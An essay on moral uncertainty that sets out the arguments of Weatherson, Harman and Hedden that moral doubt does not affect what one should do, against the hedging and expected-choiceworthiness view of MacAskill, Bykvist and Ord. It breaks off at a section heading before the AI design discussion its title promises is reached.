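# Philosophers who deny that moral uncertainty matters, and what follows for AI design

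## What it means to act on moral doubt

A person is morally uncertain when she knows the relevant non-moral facts but doubts which moral claims are true. She may know exactly how farmers raise and slaughter cattle, for example, and still be unsure whether eating beef is wrong. Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how such a person should act. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it has had sustained attention since Ted Lockhart published a book on it in 2000. Many who have written on it since think that a person in doubt should hedge, which means choosing an option because it limits how wrong she could be across the moral views she finds credible. Others think that her moral doubts never, or only rarely, affect what she should do.

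*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) uses two cases to contrast doubt about facts with doubt about morality. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle of syrup. She is fairly confident that it holds sweetener, but last week she had arsenic in a similar bottle, and she is not certain that she threw the arsenic out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, and she prefers steak. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is not wrong, though she has some doubt, as she would about any philosophical conclusion. Weatherson stipulates that the bottle does hold sweetener and that a fully informed person in Martha's position would know that steak is permissible. Carla also knows that she could safely leave out the syrup, and Martha knows that she could safely order the tofu.

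Carla's uncertainty is factual. She knows that the people who will eat the cake matter, but she doesn't know what is in the bottle. Martha knows that her steak requires killing a cow, but she is unsure how much the cow matters. Few people would dispute that Carla should leave the syrup out. Does Martha's doubt likewise give her a reason to order tofu?

Weatherson thinks Carla does something seriously wrong if she pours the syrup, even though no one comes to harm, while Martha does nothing wrong by eating the steak. He grants that this position is not intuitive. His view still allows that if eating meat is in fact wrong, Martha should not eat it, for whatever reason makes it wrong. He rejects only the idea that a chance of its being wrong is enough to make it wrong for her to eat it.

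### Two senses of "should"

Since the bottle holds sweetener, in one sense Carla could pour it without doing anything she should not. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes that sense from another with the case of Anne, whose husband is dying. Anne gives him what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. She does something she should not, because she poisons him, and also something she should, because she gives him what she has every reason to think will save him. The first "should" is objective and depends on how the world is, whatever anyone believes. The second is subjective and depends on someone's state of mind, usually the agent's own.

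The dispute about Martha is over which of her mental states count towards the subjective "should". In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Brian Hedden distinguishes two versions of it. What a person "subjectively" ought to do depends on her factual uncertainty but not her moral uncertainty, while what she "super-subjectively" ought to do, if there is such a thing, depends on both. Carla should leave out the syrup on either version, but Martha's doubt can count against the steak only on the second.

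### The case for hedging

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that the second reading is real and important. They use "credence" to mean a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory.

In MacAskill and colleagues' first case, which involves no numbers, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy either equally. She finds it plausible that animal welfare has moral value, which would make the risotto more choiceworthy, and also plausible that it has none, which would make the two dishes equally choiceworthy. The risotto is therefore better on one view and worse on neither, which decision theorists call dominance. MacAskill and colleagues hold that "in some sense, Jane would act inappropriately" by ordering the foie gras, whether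 or not eating it is wrong. If they are right, some norm must take account of her moral uncertainty, because the true moral theory may well permit both dishes.

Jane's case is persuasive partly because she loses nothing by hedging. Martha prefers steak, so hedging would probably mean a small loss for her. To argue that she should hedge too, a defender of hedging needs some way to weigh that loss against a small chance of doing a large wrong.

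The second case, "Susan and the Medicine II", requires weighing and adapts an example by Frank Jackson. In Jackson's example, a doctor, Susan, does not know which of two equally likely conditions her patient has. Each of two drugs would completely cure one condition but kill a patient with the other, while a third drug would almost cure either. Susan should surely give the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would do better. In the adapted case, her doubt is moral. She has one vial and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. If she gives the human everything, the human survives at half the welfare of a healthy person. If she gives the chimpanzee everything, it recovers completely. If she splits the drug, both survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that welfare adds up. She has credence 0.5 each in the view that chimpanzee welfare counts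 for nothing and the view that it counts as much as human welfare, and she has no time to find out more.

| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare has full value (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 + 49 = 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last column is the sum of each score multiplied by Susan's credence in that view, so splitting gets 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. Susan knows that splitting is wrong on both views, since it falls one point short of the best option on the first and two points short on the second. It still has the highest expected score by a wide margin, because each of the other options has an even chance of falling 50 points short. With these scores, splitting would still have the highest expected score if her credence in the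 full value of chimpanzee welfare were anywhere between about 2 and 96 per cent.

MacAskill and colleagues think it would be morally reckless for Susan not to split the drug. They also use the case to show that "should" must have more than one sense here. Splitting the drug is impermissible on both moral views, so if "should" had only one sense, Susan would have to give up both views once she concluded that she should split it, and nobody thinks she must do that.

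A third example challenges the distinction between moral and factual doubt. Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If only factual doubt counts, it could be extremely important for Sophie to find out which kind she has before she orders dinner. MacAskill and colleagues find this bizarre. Weatherson calls the demand to treat both kinds of doubt alike the symmetry argument. According to a review of his book *Normative Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers it the best argument against his view.

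### Two rules for the doubtful

The sum in the table is an instance of the main hedging rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness. For an option A and theories 1, 2 and so on, with credences p₁, p₂ and so on:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to theory 1. The person should choose an option with the highest total. The rule copies the standard treatment of factual risk, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default for cases in which the theories supply at least rough quantities that one can compare.

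Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, a person follows the moral theory in which she has most credence and ignores the rest. If her credence were evenly divided, Susan could give the whole vial to either patient, but she could not split it. If her credence in the human-only view rose to 0.51, she would have to give everything to the human. The obvious objection is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. A person who is 51 per cent sure that an act is slightly better than the alternative, and 49 per cent sure that it is an atrocity, would have to go ahead.

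A less obvious objection to following one's favourite theory is that the result depends on how theories are counted. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a non-consequentialist theory, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under this rule she should kill. She then realises that her credence in utilitarianism is divided between two slightly different versions, with 30 per cent in each. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so she should refrain, although killing is still right on both versions of utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined form of the rule in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson has since abandoned it because it can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in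 expectation than another available series, on every theory she finds credible.

### The need for a common scale

My Favourite Theory has one real advantage over the expected-choiceworthiness rule, in that it doesn't require comparing stakes between theories. A theory that supplies quantities of choiceworthiness usually fixes only the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps between them. Multiplying all its scores by the same positive number therefore changes nothing the theory implies, but it can change the weighted total. If we multiply every score in the human-only column of Susan's table by 50, the ranking and the proportions between the gaps in that column stay the same. The expected scores, however, become 1,275 for treating the human, 1,274 for splitting and 50 for treating the chimpanzee, so Susan should no longer split the drug.

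Her two views differ only about chimpanzees, so it makes sense to refuse the multiplication and let a unit of human welfare count the same on both. Other pairs of theories have less in common. Harman describes a person torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push one man in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Applying the rule requires knowing whether letting the five die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing the one is on the Kantian view, and it is very hard to see what would settle this.

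Hedden shows that the problem arises even between closely related theories. Suppose a person is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether to maximise the total or the average, and she could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion at the cost of halving average happiness. If a world's value is its total happiness on one view and its average happiness on the other, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. She should then raise the population unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident that the average view is right, which Hedden calls crazy. One could multiply the average by some large number, but he finds no basis in either theory for choosing that number.

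Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- Andrew Sepielli once suggested fixing the scale wherever two theories coincide, a proposal he later disavowed. Hedden objects that the total and average views coincide in too many places. In a world with one person at happiness 10, both come to 10. In a world with two people at 10, the total is 20 and the average is still 10. The two views have the same proportions between gaps in both sorts of world, so one could fix the scale in either, and the results contradict each other.
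- Lockhart would treat the distance between the best and worst available options as equal for all theories in every choice. That excludes in advance the possibility that a decision matters far more on one theory than on another.
- MacAskill and Ord, with Owen Cotton-Barratt, would equalise the spread of each theory's scores (its variance) across all possible options, not just those at hand.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that when they aren't, a method of this last kind is a principled substitute.

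However that turns out, the problem is a stronger objection to one rule for acting on moral doubt than to the idea that moral doubt matters. Jane only needs to know that the risotto is better on one view and worse on none, which doesn't require a common scale.

### Hedden's doubts about the whole project

Hedden thinks the expected-choiceworthiness rule would face a problem even if moral theories shared a common scale. Many people believe that giving a large sum to charity is admirable but not required. The rule gives an unacceptable result whether such a theory scores giving higher than saving or the same. In the first case, giving becomes compulsory, even for someone who is certain of the theory. In the second, even the slightest credence in a mild egoism, on which saving is slightly better, makes the rule favour saving.

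Hedden then asks why anyone wanted a "should" that responds to moral doubt. Philosophers introduced the subjective "should" because facts are often out of reach, because people need guidance they can use, and because blameless ignorance of the facts excuses wrongdoing. Hedden suspects that none of these reasons applies to moral doubt. Fundamental moral truths may be a priori, and so knowable in principle by reflection alone. A person who feels unsure already has ordinary reasons to think harder, without a special theory. Philosophers dispute whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Even if it does, a brutal upbringing can also excuse a man's violent act, though there is no sense in which he ought to have committed it. Hedden tentatively concludes that, by default, "there are no rules for how to act in light of moral uncertainty", but admits that the case is not watertight.

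The point about reflection is the weakest of these, because being able to work out a truth in principle does not make it sensible to act as though one already had. Anyone can, in principle, work out the thousandth decimal digit of π, but MacAskill and colleagues observe that a person who has not done so should still pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

### Who holds what

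Weatherson, Harman and Hedden are the leading philosophers who deny that moral uncertainty matters. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson extended his position to belief as well as action, arguing that what matters is that people live up to the correct principles, whether or not those are their own. Harman allows exceptions, saying that moral beliefs are "usually" irrelevant to how a person should act. By contrast, Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Sepielli, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have all defended some version of the expected-choiceworthiness rule.

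My Favourite Theory is a rule for moral uncertainty, although, like the deniers' position, it involves no hedging. Podgorski classes it as one in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, since what a person should do under it depends on her credences in moral theories. Suppose that Susan has credence 0.6 in the human-only view and that chimpanzee welfare in fact counts in full. Under My Favourite Theory, she should give the whole vial to the human. If the deniers are right, she should give it all to the chimpanzee, even though she thinks that option is more likely than not to be gravely wrong.

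## Weatherson's case that taking a moral risk is not a wrong

The verdict that Susan should give everything to the chimpanzee follows from a general view that Weatherson calls normative externalism. On this view, the most important norms for guiding and judging action and belief are external to the person they apply to. Susan may not know the norms, and her evidence about them may be misleading, but neither affects what she should do. Carla's doubt about the bottle still affects what she should do, because endangering people is wrong whether or not she thinks it is.

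Normative internalists, by contrast, think it is very important that people live up to their own standards. Weatherson offers Robespierre as a counterexample, because he followed his principles and people went to the guillotine on flimsy pretexts. An internalist could reply that people should live up to the principles it is rational for them to accept, but Weatherson thinks this leads to a dilemma. If "rational" means only that a principle fits the person's other beliefs, a consistent fanatic passes the test. If it means that the evidence supports the principle, whatever the person thinks, the standard is no longer internal. Bruce Russell, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sees a middle ground in which people could be held to making a good-faith effort with the evidence they have and ought to have. Robespierre would probably fail that test, since he ignored the evidence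 in front of him.

### Are moral and factual doubt alike?

In his book, Weatherson responds to the obvious complaint that externalism treats Carla and Martha differently for no good reason. He argues that, on reflection, people do not find the two kinds of doubt alike.

People look back differently on factual and moral mistakes. In the 2014 paper, Weatherson describes Hannah, who takes her spouse to a nice restaurant that happens to have received bad supplies, and the spouse falls very sick. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, so she cannot go. Both did what seemed right to them. When they discover their mistakes, Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but need not reproach herself, while Hannibal should feel ashamed and guilty. This is good evidence that a sincere moral mistake can still be a wrong. It bears less on hedging, because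 Hannibal had no doubts to hedge against.

The book's next example does involve doubt. A woman is unsure whether a mid- to late-term abortion is morally like killing a three-year-old. She can help a friend obtain one, turn the friend in to the authorities, or do nothing. Weatherson thinks she should help her friend if abortion is permissible and turn her in if it is like murder. He thinks she should not do nothing, even though that looks like the safe option, like splitting the vial in Susan's case.

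However, the example differs from Susan's, in which splitting the vial was nearly the best option on both of her views. If abortion is like killing a three-year-old, doing nothing while a friend arranges one is itself terrible, and if it isn't, doing nothing means failing a friend who needs help. A defender of hedging could therefore agree that doing nothing is a poor choice, since it may do badly on both views. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, the philosopher Claire Field argues more generally that we can explain away the apparent differences between moral and factual doubt by looking more closely at cases with this structure.

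Weatherson also argues that even people who find the symmetry intuitive must give it up, because nobody can treat every kind of ignorance alike. People can be wrong about their own principles as well as about facts and morality. A judge might believe in proportionate punishment but misunderstand what it requires, and so impose a savage sentence. The sentence is wrong by both the correct principles and his own, though he thinks he has followed his own. If all ignorance deserved the same treatment, there should be something good to say about his conduct, but Weatherson finds nothing plausible. He thinks that this one exception removes any reason to insist that moral ignorance must count in the same way as factual ignorance.

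That is a fair point against anyone who starts from a rule about ignorance in general, but MacAskill and colleagues don't need one. They can rely on the judgement that Susan would be reckless not to split the drug, and on Sophie's inability to tell which kind of doubt she has about chickens.

### The incoherence argument

Weatherson describes a "Might" Argument that Martha should not eat the steak, because eating it might be wrong and eating the tofu is definitely permissible. The argument does not carry over to the law, since a legislator who bans meat also takes a moral risk. Weatherson objects that the argument is missing a premise. The simplest candidate, which he calls ProbWrong, is that if one of two options might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first.

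Suppose that someone is in the following four states:

1. She is certain of ProbWrong.
2. She thinks it very likely that she may eat meat, but has a little doubt.
3. She has no doubt at all that she may eat vegetables.
4. She knows for certain that the first three statements are true of her.

Given states 2 and 3, eating meat might be wrong, and she has a safe alternative. She knows this about herself and accepts ProbWrong, so she can deduce that eating meat is wrong. But then she should be certain that it is wrong, which contradicts state 2. Even if she began 99 per cent confident that eating meat was permissible, the deduction would reduce that confidence to zero. She can avoid this only if she has no doubt that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson finds this absurd, because these are hard questions and it is not incoherent to be unsure of the answers.

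The deduction works only if "wrong" means the same thing both times it appears in ProbWrong. Lockhart's version avoids the problem by replacing the second "wrong" with "irrational". MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two levels of moral "ought". The correct moral theory determines what a person ought to do at the first level, and her credences about the first level determine what she ought to do at the second. Martha can therefore be 99 per cent confident that eating the steak is permissible at the first level and still be certain that, at the second, she ought not to eat it.

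Weatherson suspects that principles like Lockhart's draw their appeal from ProbWrong. He also thinks it sounds wrong to call Martha merely irrational and not at all immoral. He doesn't try to refute the alternatives one by one, which he compares to playing Whack-a-Mole. His objection to "irrational" has some force, but it doesn't apply to a second-level "ought" that is itself moral.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that people morally criticise someone who knows the facts and does what she thinks is very likely wrong when she has an option that she knows to be safe. In 2014, Weatherson accepted that a person who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway can be criticised, even if it turns out not to be wrong. He called such a person a hypocrite, whose willingness to give up on morality for a tastier meal reveals a bad character. Huckleberry Finn also acts against his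 moral beliefs when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but he does it for a great good. By 2019, Weatherson denied that there is anything wrong with hypocrisy. If a hypocritical act seems wrong, he thinks, some other feature of the act explains why.

In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Andrew Sepielli (2016) defends hedging but agrees that no one can repair the "Might" Argument. To know what to do when morally uncertain, a person needs to know how wrong an act might be and how strong the reasons for it might be, not just that it might be wrong. The incoherence argument therefore refutes a principle that many defenders of hedging need not accept.

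For a while Weatherson thought he had a more general proof that hedging was incoherent, based on an argument by David Lewis. Let good acts have value 1 and bad acts value 0, and let A° be the claim that act A is good. Someone who values acts by how likely they are to be good would seem to accept V(A) = Pr(A°), where V(A) is the value of A. With some further assumptions, Lewis's argument yields Pr(A°) = Pr(A° | A), which means that learning someone did A could never be evidence that A was good. That is absurd, because if a person with good moral judgement chose an act, that is some evidence that the act is good.

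Weatherson (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, concluded that he had been wrong, because the proof mixes two versions of hedging and neither kind of hedger accepts all its premises. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of being good and B has a 0.9 chance, but Hero is such a good judge of acts like A that if she did A, it would certainly be good. An "evidential" hedger goes by the probability that an act is good given that Hero does it, so she favours A and rejects the first equation. A "causal" hedger favours B and accepts the first equation, but she rejects a later step, which weights the value of each possible world by its probability given the act.

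### Concern for morality as such

The motivation argument is more important to Weatherson's case. Martha does not value the cow's interests over her dinner and, since steak is in fact permissible, she does not have to. He infers that her only possible motive for refusing the steak is a desire to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be. This is caring about morality de dicto, as opposed to de re, which means caring about the things that in fact make acts right, such as a child's safety or a promise.

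Weatherson takes the distinction from Michael Smith, who wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice, their children and their friends. Smith calls caring only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice". A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child does it for the child. Weatherson thinks rightness as such should not be a motive at all, even alongside others. He admits that people who make sacrifices for the sake of conscience are an awkward case for this view. He has to say that they are really acting on some value such as freedom or justice, even if they cannot say which and would describe their own motive differently.

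MacAskill and colleagues first reply that even a fetishist can act rationally or irrationally. People can pursue immoral preferences well or badly, and the same is true of an unattractive concern for rightness, so there is still a rational way for people with that concern to act when in doubt. This reply is correct but limited, because if only people with a defective motive had reason to hedge, it would be odd to recommend hedging to anyone else.

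MacAskill and colleagues therefore also deny that the motive is defective. Suppose that an agent can press button A or button B and has no idea what either does. She finds two moral theories credible. On one, pressing either button is right, and on the other, pressing A is right and pressing B is wrong. A conscientious person would press A, since pressing B risks doing wrong for no gain. They extend the reasoning to cases where both buttons carry a risk. If pressing A might be a major wrong and pressing B might be a minor one, and she finds the two possibilities equally likely, she should press B.

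The button case does suggest that concern for rightness as such is sometimes healthy, since the agent has nothing else to go on. But an externalist can accept this and still say that Martha may eat her steak. The agent doesn't know what button B does, and it might injure someone, so her caution may be a response to a factual risk. Martha knows what happened to the cow and is unsure only whether eating it is wrong.

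MacAskill and colleagues add that a person can care about rightness alongside the things that make acts right, such as other people's wellbeing, promises and honesty, though someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient. Weatherson had anticipated this reply. He argues that if rightness is only one consideration, others may outweigh it, and the "Might" Argument fails. He is right about the "Might" Argument, which treats any chance of wrongdoing as decisive, but his objection does not count against the expected-choiceworthiness rule, under which a small chance of wrongdoing can always be outweighed.

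Sepielli denies that Martha needs any concern for rightness as such. If her credence that animal suffering matters morally is 0.5, the suffering itself can move her, though less than if she were certain. Smith likewise thinks, in his own later account of moral motivation, that the force of a moral judgement depends partly on how confident the person is, and he doesn't regard motivation by uncertain judgements as any more fetishistic than motivation by certain ones. Martha might well explain herself by mentioning the chance that she would be doing something very wrong. Sepielli suggests that she would say this only because mentioning the cow alone would imply that she was certain its interests mattered.

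Weatherson partly answers this with the case of Annie, which he adapts from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Annie receives some evidence that her brother Jack has done something horrible. Her credence in his guilt rises slightly, but she can coherently value their relationship just as much as before. Martha may likewise give some credence to the view that the cow matters without coming to value its interests. This shows only that Martha can coherently remain unmoved, whereas the fetishism argument requires the stronger claim that if she did refuse the steak, she would have to do it from the wrong motive.

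Sepielli argues that a norm in favour of hedging could be true even if hedging required a bad motive. We do not usually tell people to avoid an otherwise advisable act just because they would do it for a bad reason. Someone who avoided an act for that reason would show a more twisted fetishism than anything Weatherson describes. It is also unclear what better motive a person already in doubt could have. If she ignores her uncertainty, she has to take what Sepielli calls a leap of faith, which is hardly more virtuous.

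This is the strongest reply to the fetishism argument because it succeeds even if Weatherson is right about Martha's psychology.

Moral inquiry also poses a difficulty for Weatherson. He thinks it is good to reflect on what is right, and he explains such reflection as an attempt to systematise and reconcile the values we already have. Sepielli replies that systematising one's values seems just as remote from people's welfare as trying to find out what is good. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought at length about how much chimpanzees matter. Intuitively, she should buy the letter before treating anyone. But whichever view of chimpanzees is correct, buying the letter and then giving the right treatment is slightly worse than just giving the right treatment. So if Susan ought simply to do whatever is in fact right, she ought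 not to buy the letter.

### Bob and the art gallery

Carla's case makes hedging look sensible, so Weatherson counters with a comparison from self-interest. Ricky is in Carla's position, except that he is baking the cake for himself, and it would be irrational for him to pour the syrup. Bob's doubt is about what makes a life go well. He is fairly sure, and in the example he is right, that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but a colleague he respects thinks that only personal love and the appreciation of beauty matter. Bob could stop at a gallery on his way home, but he doesn't enjoy visual art, so he takes a slightly more direct route.

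Bruce would enjoy the gallery, but he would enjoy playing video games with his friends a little more. He gives some credence to John Stuart Mill's view that higher pleasures are worth more than lower ones, but plays the games anyway. Weatherson thinks both men are rational.

Weatherson's explanation is that it is irrational for Bob to risk his health, happiness or friendships for no gain, because his welfare consists of those things, but not necessarily irrational for him to risk something that only might be part of welfare. Bob knows that the gallery would do nothing for his health, happiness or friendships, so skipping it does not risk his actual welfare. He would go only if he cared about welfare as such, which Weatherson finds as perverse as refusing steak out of concern for morality as such.

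Sepielli notes that the argument needs the premise that doubts about welfare are irrelevant, and a defender of hedging can deny it. The two examples are a poor test of this premise because so little is at stake. Bob thinks his colleague is probably wrong, and one more gallery visit would presumably add little to Bob's life even if the colleague were right.

Suppose instead that a drug would cure Bob's mild hay fever but permanently destroy his ability to appreciate beauty, and that he thinks his colleague's theory has a 40% chance of being true. If the theory is false and losing this ability would not affect his health, happiness or friendships, Weatherson's account implies that Bob can rationally take the drug. Many people would probably think taking it was rash. If they are right, the comparison with self-interest supports hedging about morality too.

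### Cowardice, free-riding and murder

Weatherson objects only to concern about right and wrong as such. Philosophers call "wrong" a thin moral term because it condemns an act without describing it. "Cowardly" is thicker because it also describes the act. He accepts that a good person may avoid an act because it risks being cowardly or free-riding, or because it might violate the Golden Rule. Martha could therefore have a reason not to eat meat from an animal someone else killed, since leaving the killing to others may be cowardly. Weatherson thinks this reason is weak and easily overridden, because the vice is not especially serious and eating meat probably isn't an instance of it.

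This concession is larger than it looks. Martha may know exactly how the cow died and why she wants the steak, and still wonder whether eating it is cowardly. Her doubt would then be moral, yet Weatherson accepts that it gives her a reason. He also judges the strength of that reason by how bad the vice is and how likely she is to show it, much as the expected-choiceworthiness rule weights the seriousness of a wrong by its probability.

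Sepielli argues that such reasons need not be weak. Martha might refuse the steak because she does not want to do something tantamount to murder, which is close to how Sepielli thought when he was first persuaded that moral doubt counts. The pleasure of a steak does not easily outweigh even a modest chance of doing that. Weatherson could reply that "murder" means something wrong by definition, so wanting to avoid murder is just wanting to avoid wrongdoing. But most terms for vices imply a reason against the act, and Weatherson allows people to be moved by considerations described in those terms.

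The concession therefore gives defenders of hedging most of what they want in choices like Martha's, since people who worry about eating meat can usually describe the worry in terms of cruelty or killing. It helps them much less with Hedden's example of a person who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness. Choosing the wrong one would not be cowardly, cruel or unfair, so Weatherson can still hold that her doubt makes no difference to what she should do.

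## Harman's case that moral beliefs do not settle what to do

Weatherson's main argument is about the motives of people who hedge. Harman reaches a similar conclusion by asking whom we should blame. She calls the view she opposes Uncertaintism. According to Uncertaintists, how a person subjectively should act depends on her moral credences as well as on her beliefs about the facts. Harman points out what this implies for people who have no doubts at all. If someone is certain of a false moral view, all her credence is in that view, so an Uncertaintist has to accept that she should do what it requires. Harman's main argument is short:

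1. If Uncertaintism is true, people who do wrong because they are certain of a false moral view are not to blame for what they do.
2. But being certain of a false moral view does not free people from blame.
3. So Uncertaintism is false.

The first premise depends on Harman's view that a person is to blame for an act only if she subjectively should not have done it. That is why we don't blame Anne, who unknowingly poisoned her husband. If a sincere fanatic also does what he subjectively should do, he is as blameless as Anne.

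Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, rejects Harman's argument but thinks Harman can easily answer one objection to it, that a theory of moral doubt need not apply to people without doubts. Suppose someone is unsure which of several moral theories is true, but all of them rank the same act highest, and that act is in fact wrong. Every rule for acting on moral doubt would then recommend that act.

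### Does a false moral belief excuse?

Harman admits that her second premise is controversial. She argues that although Anne's false belief about a bottle excuses her, this does not show that false moral beliefs excuse people too. Anne is blameless, she says, because she did not know that she was poisoning anyone, or even that she might be. We can explain this with the principle that people are to blame only if they believe their act has the features that make it wrong, without adding that they must also believe that those features make it wrong.

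Harman's main example is Max, who works for a Mafia "family". He is convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake, and he would be ashamed not to. He knows he is killing innocent people, and she thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

Harman thinks Max is to blame for more than the way he came by his beliefs. Some philosophers would blame him only for that, since he cannot have thought properly about morality or listened to other people's arguments. Harman also denies that he must have been careless, because ethics is hard and people who think about it conscientiously still get it wrong. She would blame Max even if he had thought about morality as much as most people do, taken the objections seriously, and concluded that everyone else had fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

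Harman holds that people are to blame for wrongdoing when it results from not caring enough, de re, about what matters morally, such as the lives of Max's victims. She grants that blaming Max for the killings but not for the belief behind them would be odd, so she blames him for both. In her view, believing that he is required to kill these people is itself a way of caring too little about them.

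MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone excuses no one, citing Hitler as an example. They think what matters is whether the person made an effort. Susan considered all the moral and factual evidence and still could not tell which treatment was right, so she deserves praise for avoiding the risk of a grave wrong. Someone who does her best to find out what makes acts wrong, and fails, "has done all we can expect from her".

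This is persuasive for Susan but harder to accept for the reflective version of Max. MacAskill and colleagues could say that an ordinary amount of thought falls well short of doing one's best, especially before killing someone. But they would apparently have to excuse a Max who had tried as hard as Susan.

Geyer is more willing to accept this, and suspects we blame Max because we assume his beliefs are unjustified. Suppose Max grew up among people who thought such killings were right, and the most articulate and authoritative people he knew agreed. As details like these are added, Geyer becomes much less inclined to blame him. Geyer also describes Glinda, whose view of abortion is justified but mistaken. In one version, she is confident that abortion is wrong when it is not, and she has a strong moral reason to have one, because giving birth might kill her and leave her other children without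 a mother. Geyer expects that we would not blame her whatever she did.

Uncertaintists could therefore revise their view so that only justified moral credences count. Harman replies that if other people's testimony can justify false moral beliefs, it might justify Max's, and she would still blame him. She thinks a belief can be both justified and blameworthy. For example, a sister might have just enough evidence to justify believing that her brother committed a serious crime, but still owe him the benefit of the doubt. Harman's second premise is the part of her argument most open to dispute, since anyone who shares Geyer's reaction to the longer story about Max will reject it.

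Weatherson doubts that accepting moral ignorance as an excuse would help much. Philosophers who accept it, such as Susan Wolf and Cheshire Calhoun, think it excuses only in a narrow range of cases, and a wrongdoer may be unable to tell whether his case is one of them. People also need an excuse only if they have done something wrong.

### Barbara, Bernard and Bob

Harman calls her view Actualism because it holds that what people subjectively should do depends on the actual moral truth and on their non-moral beliefs. Their moral beliefs usually matter only as evidence about the facts. She explains the view with three people who have the same credences. Each is 90 per cent sure that an act is morally required and 10 per cent sure that it is deeply wrong. If the act is required, not doing it would be a lesser wrong.

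Barbara is a police officer and a poor shot who has promised her superior that she will practise today. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets at the shooting range, and that if so she would very likely hit the cleaner. Everyone agrees that she should not shoot. An Actualist holds that the reason is that she might kill someone, and that her belief that killing is wrong adds nothing to that reason.

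Bernard is a slaveholder in the United States in the early 1800s who beats the people he has enslaved when he thinks they have not worked hard enough. He thinks he is probably required to do so to preserve his community's way of life, but some abolitionist speeches have given him doubts. Again both sides agree that he should stop. Harman thinks cases like Bernard's are an important reason why people find Uncertaintism attractive, but in her view he should stop because he knows he is beating captives who work for him without pay. An advantage of her explanation is that it gives Bernard the same reason to stop even if he has never heard an abolitionist speak.

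The two views disagree about the case of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he already taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker does not dispute any of Bob's factual beliefs, and Bob knows that women are not inherently worse drivers. He is 90 per cent sure that he should teach Sue and 10 per cent sure that the speaker is right.

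Suppose that refusing is wrong by 1 unit if Bob's usual view is correct, and that teaching her is wrong by *k* units if the speaker is right:

- expected wrongness of refusing = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- expected wrongness of teaching her = 0.1 × *k*

If *k* is 5, teaching Sue has the lower expected wrongness, at 0.5. Under the hedging rule, Bob should refuse once *k* is more than 9. Harman disagrees. Bob would be breaking his promise and treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female. Sue could reasonably resent this, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk. It is also strange that Bob's duty to Sue could disappear just because the speaker described the sin as ten times worse, when nothing about Sue had changed.

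Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, agrees that Bob should not refuse. He replaces credences with what he calls epistemic probabilities. A person who has some credence in a claim expresses that credence by saying "there is a chance that this is true", and Sepielli thinks she should be guided by that chance, not by the fact that she has the credence. The probability and the credence can differ, just as a claim can be false although someone believes it. Bob gives the speaker's view a credence of 10 per cent, but Sepielli puts its probability at about zero, because he thinks morality is about things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role".

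This gives the right answer about Bob, but it makes what he should do now depend on a probability that he himself would not accept, which brings Sepielli close to the externalists. "About zero" may also be too high. If the probability were one in a thousand, Bob should still refuse once *k* was more than 999.

Actualism also has awkward results. Harman considers Arthur, who has many bad moral views. An oracle tells Arthur that pushing a green button is morally required, so he concludes that the button must do one of several things he approves of, all of which are wrong. An Actualist has to say that, given these beliefs about the button, Arthur should not push it, even though the oracle is right. Harman admits that this might seem bizarre, but suggests that it may seem less so if Arthur is to blame for his moral views.

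### Is there an interesting "should" that depends on moral credences?

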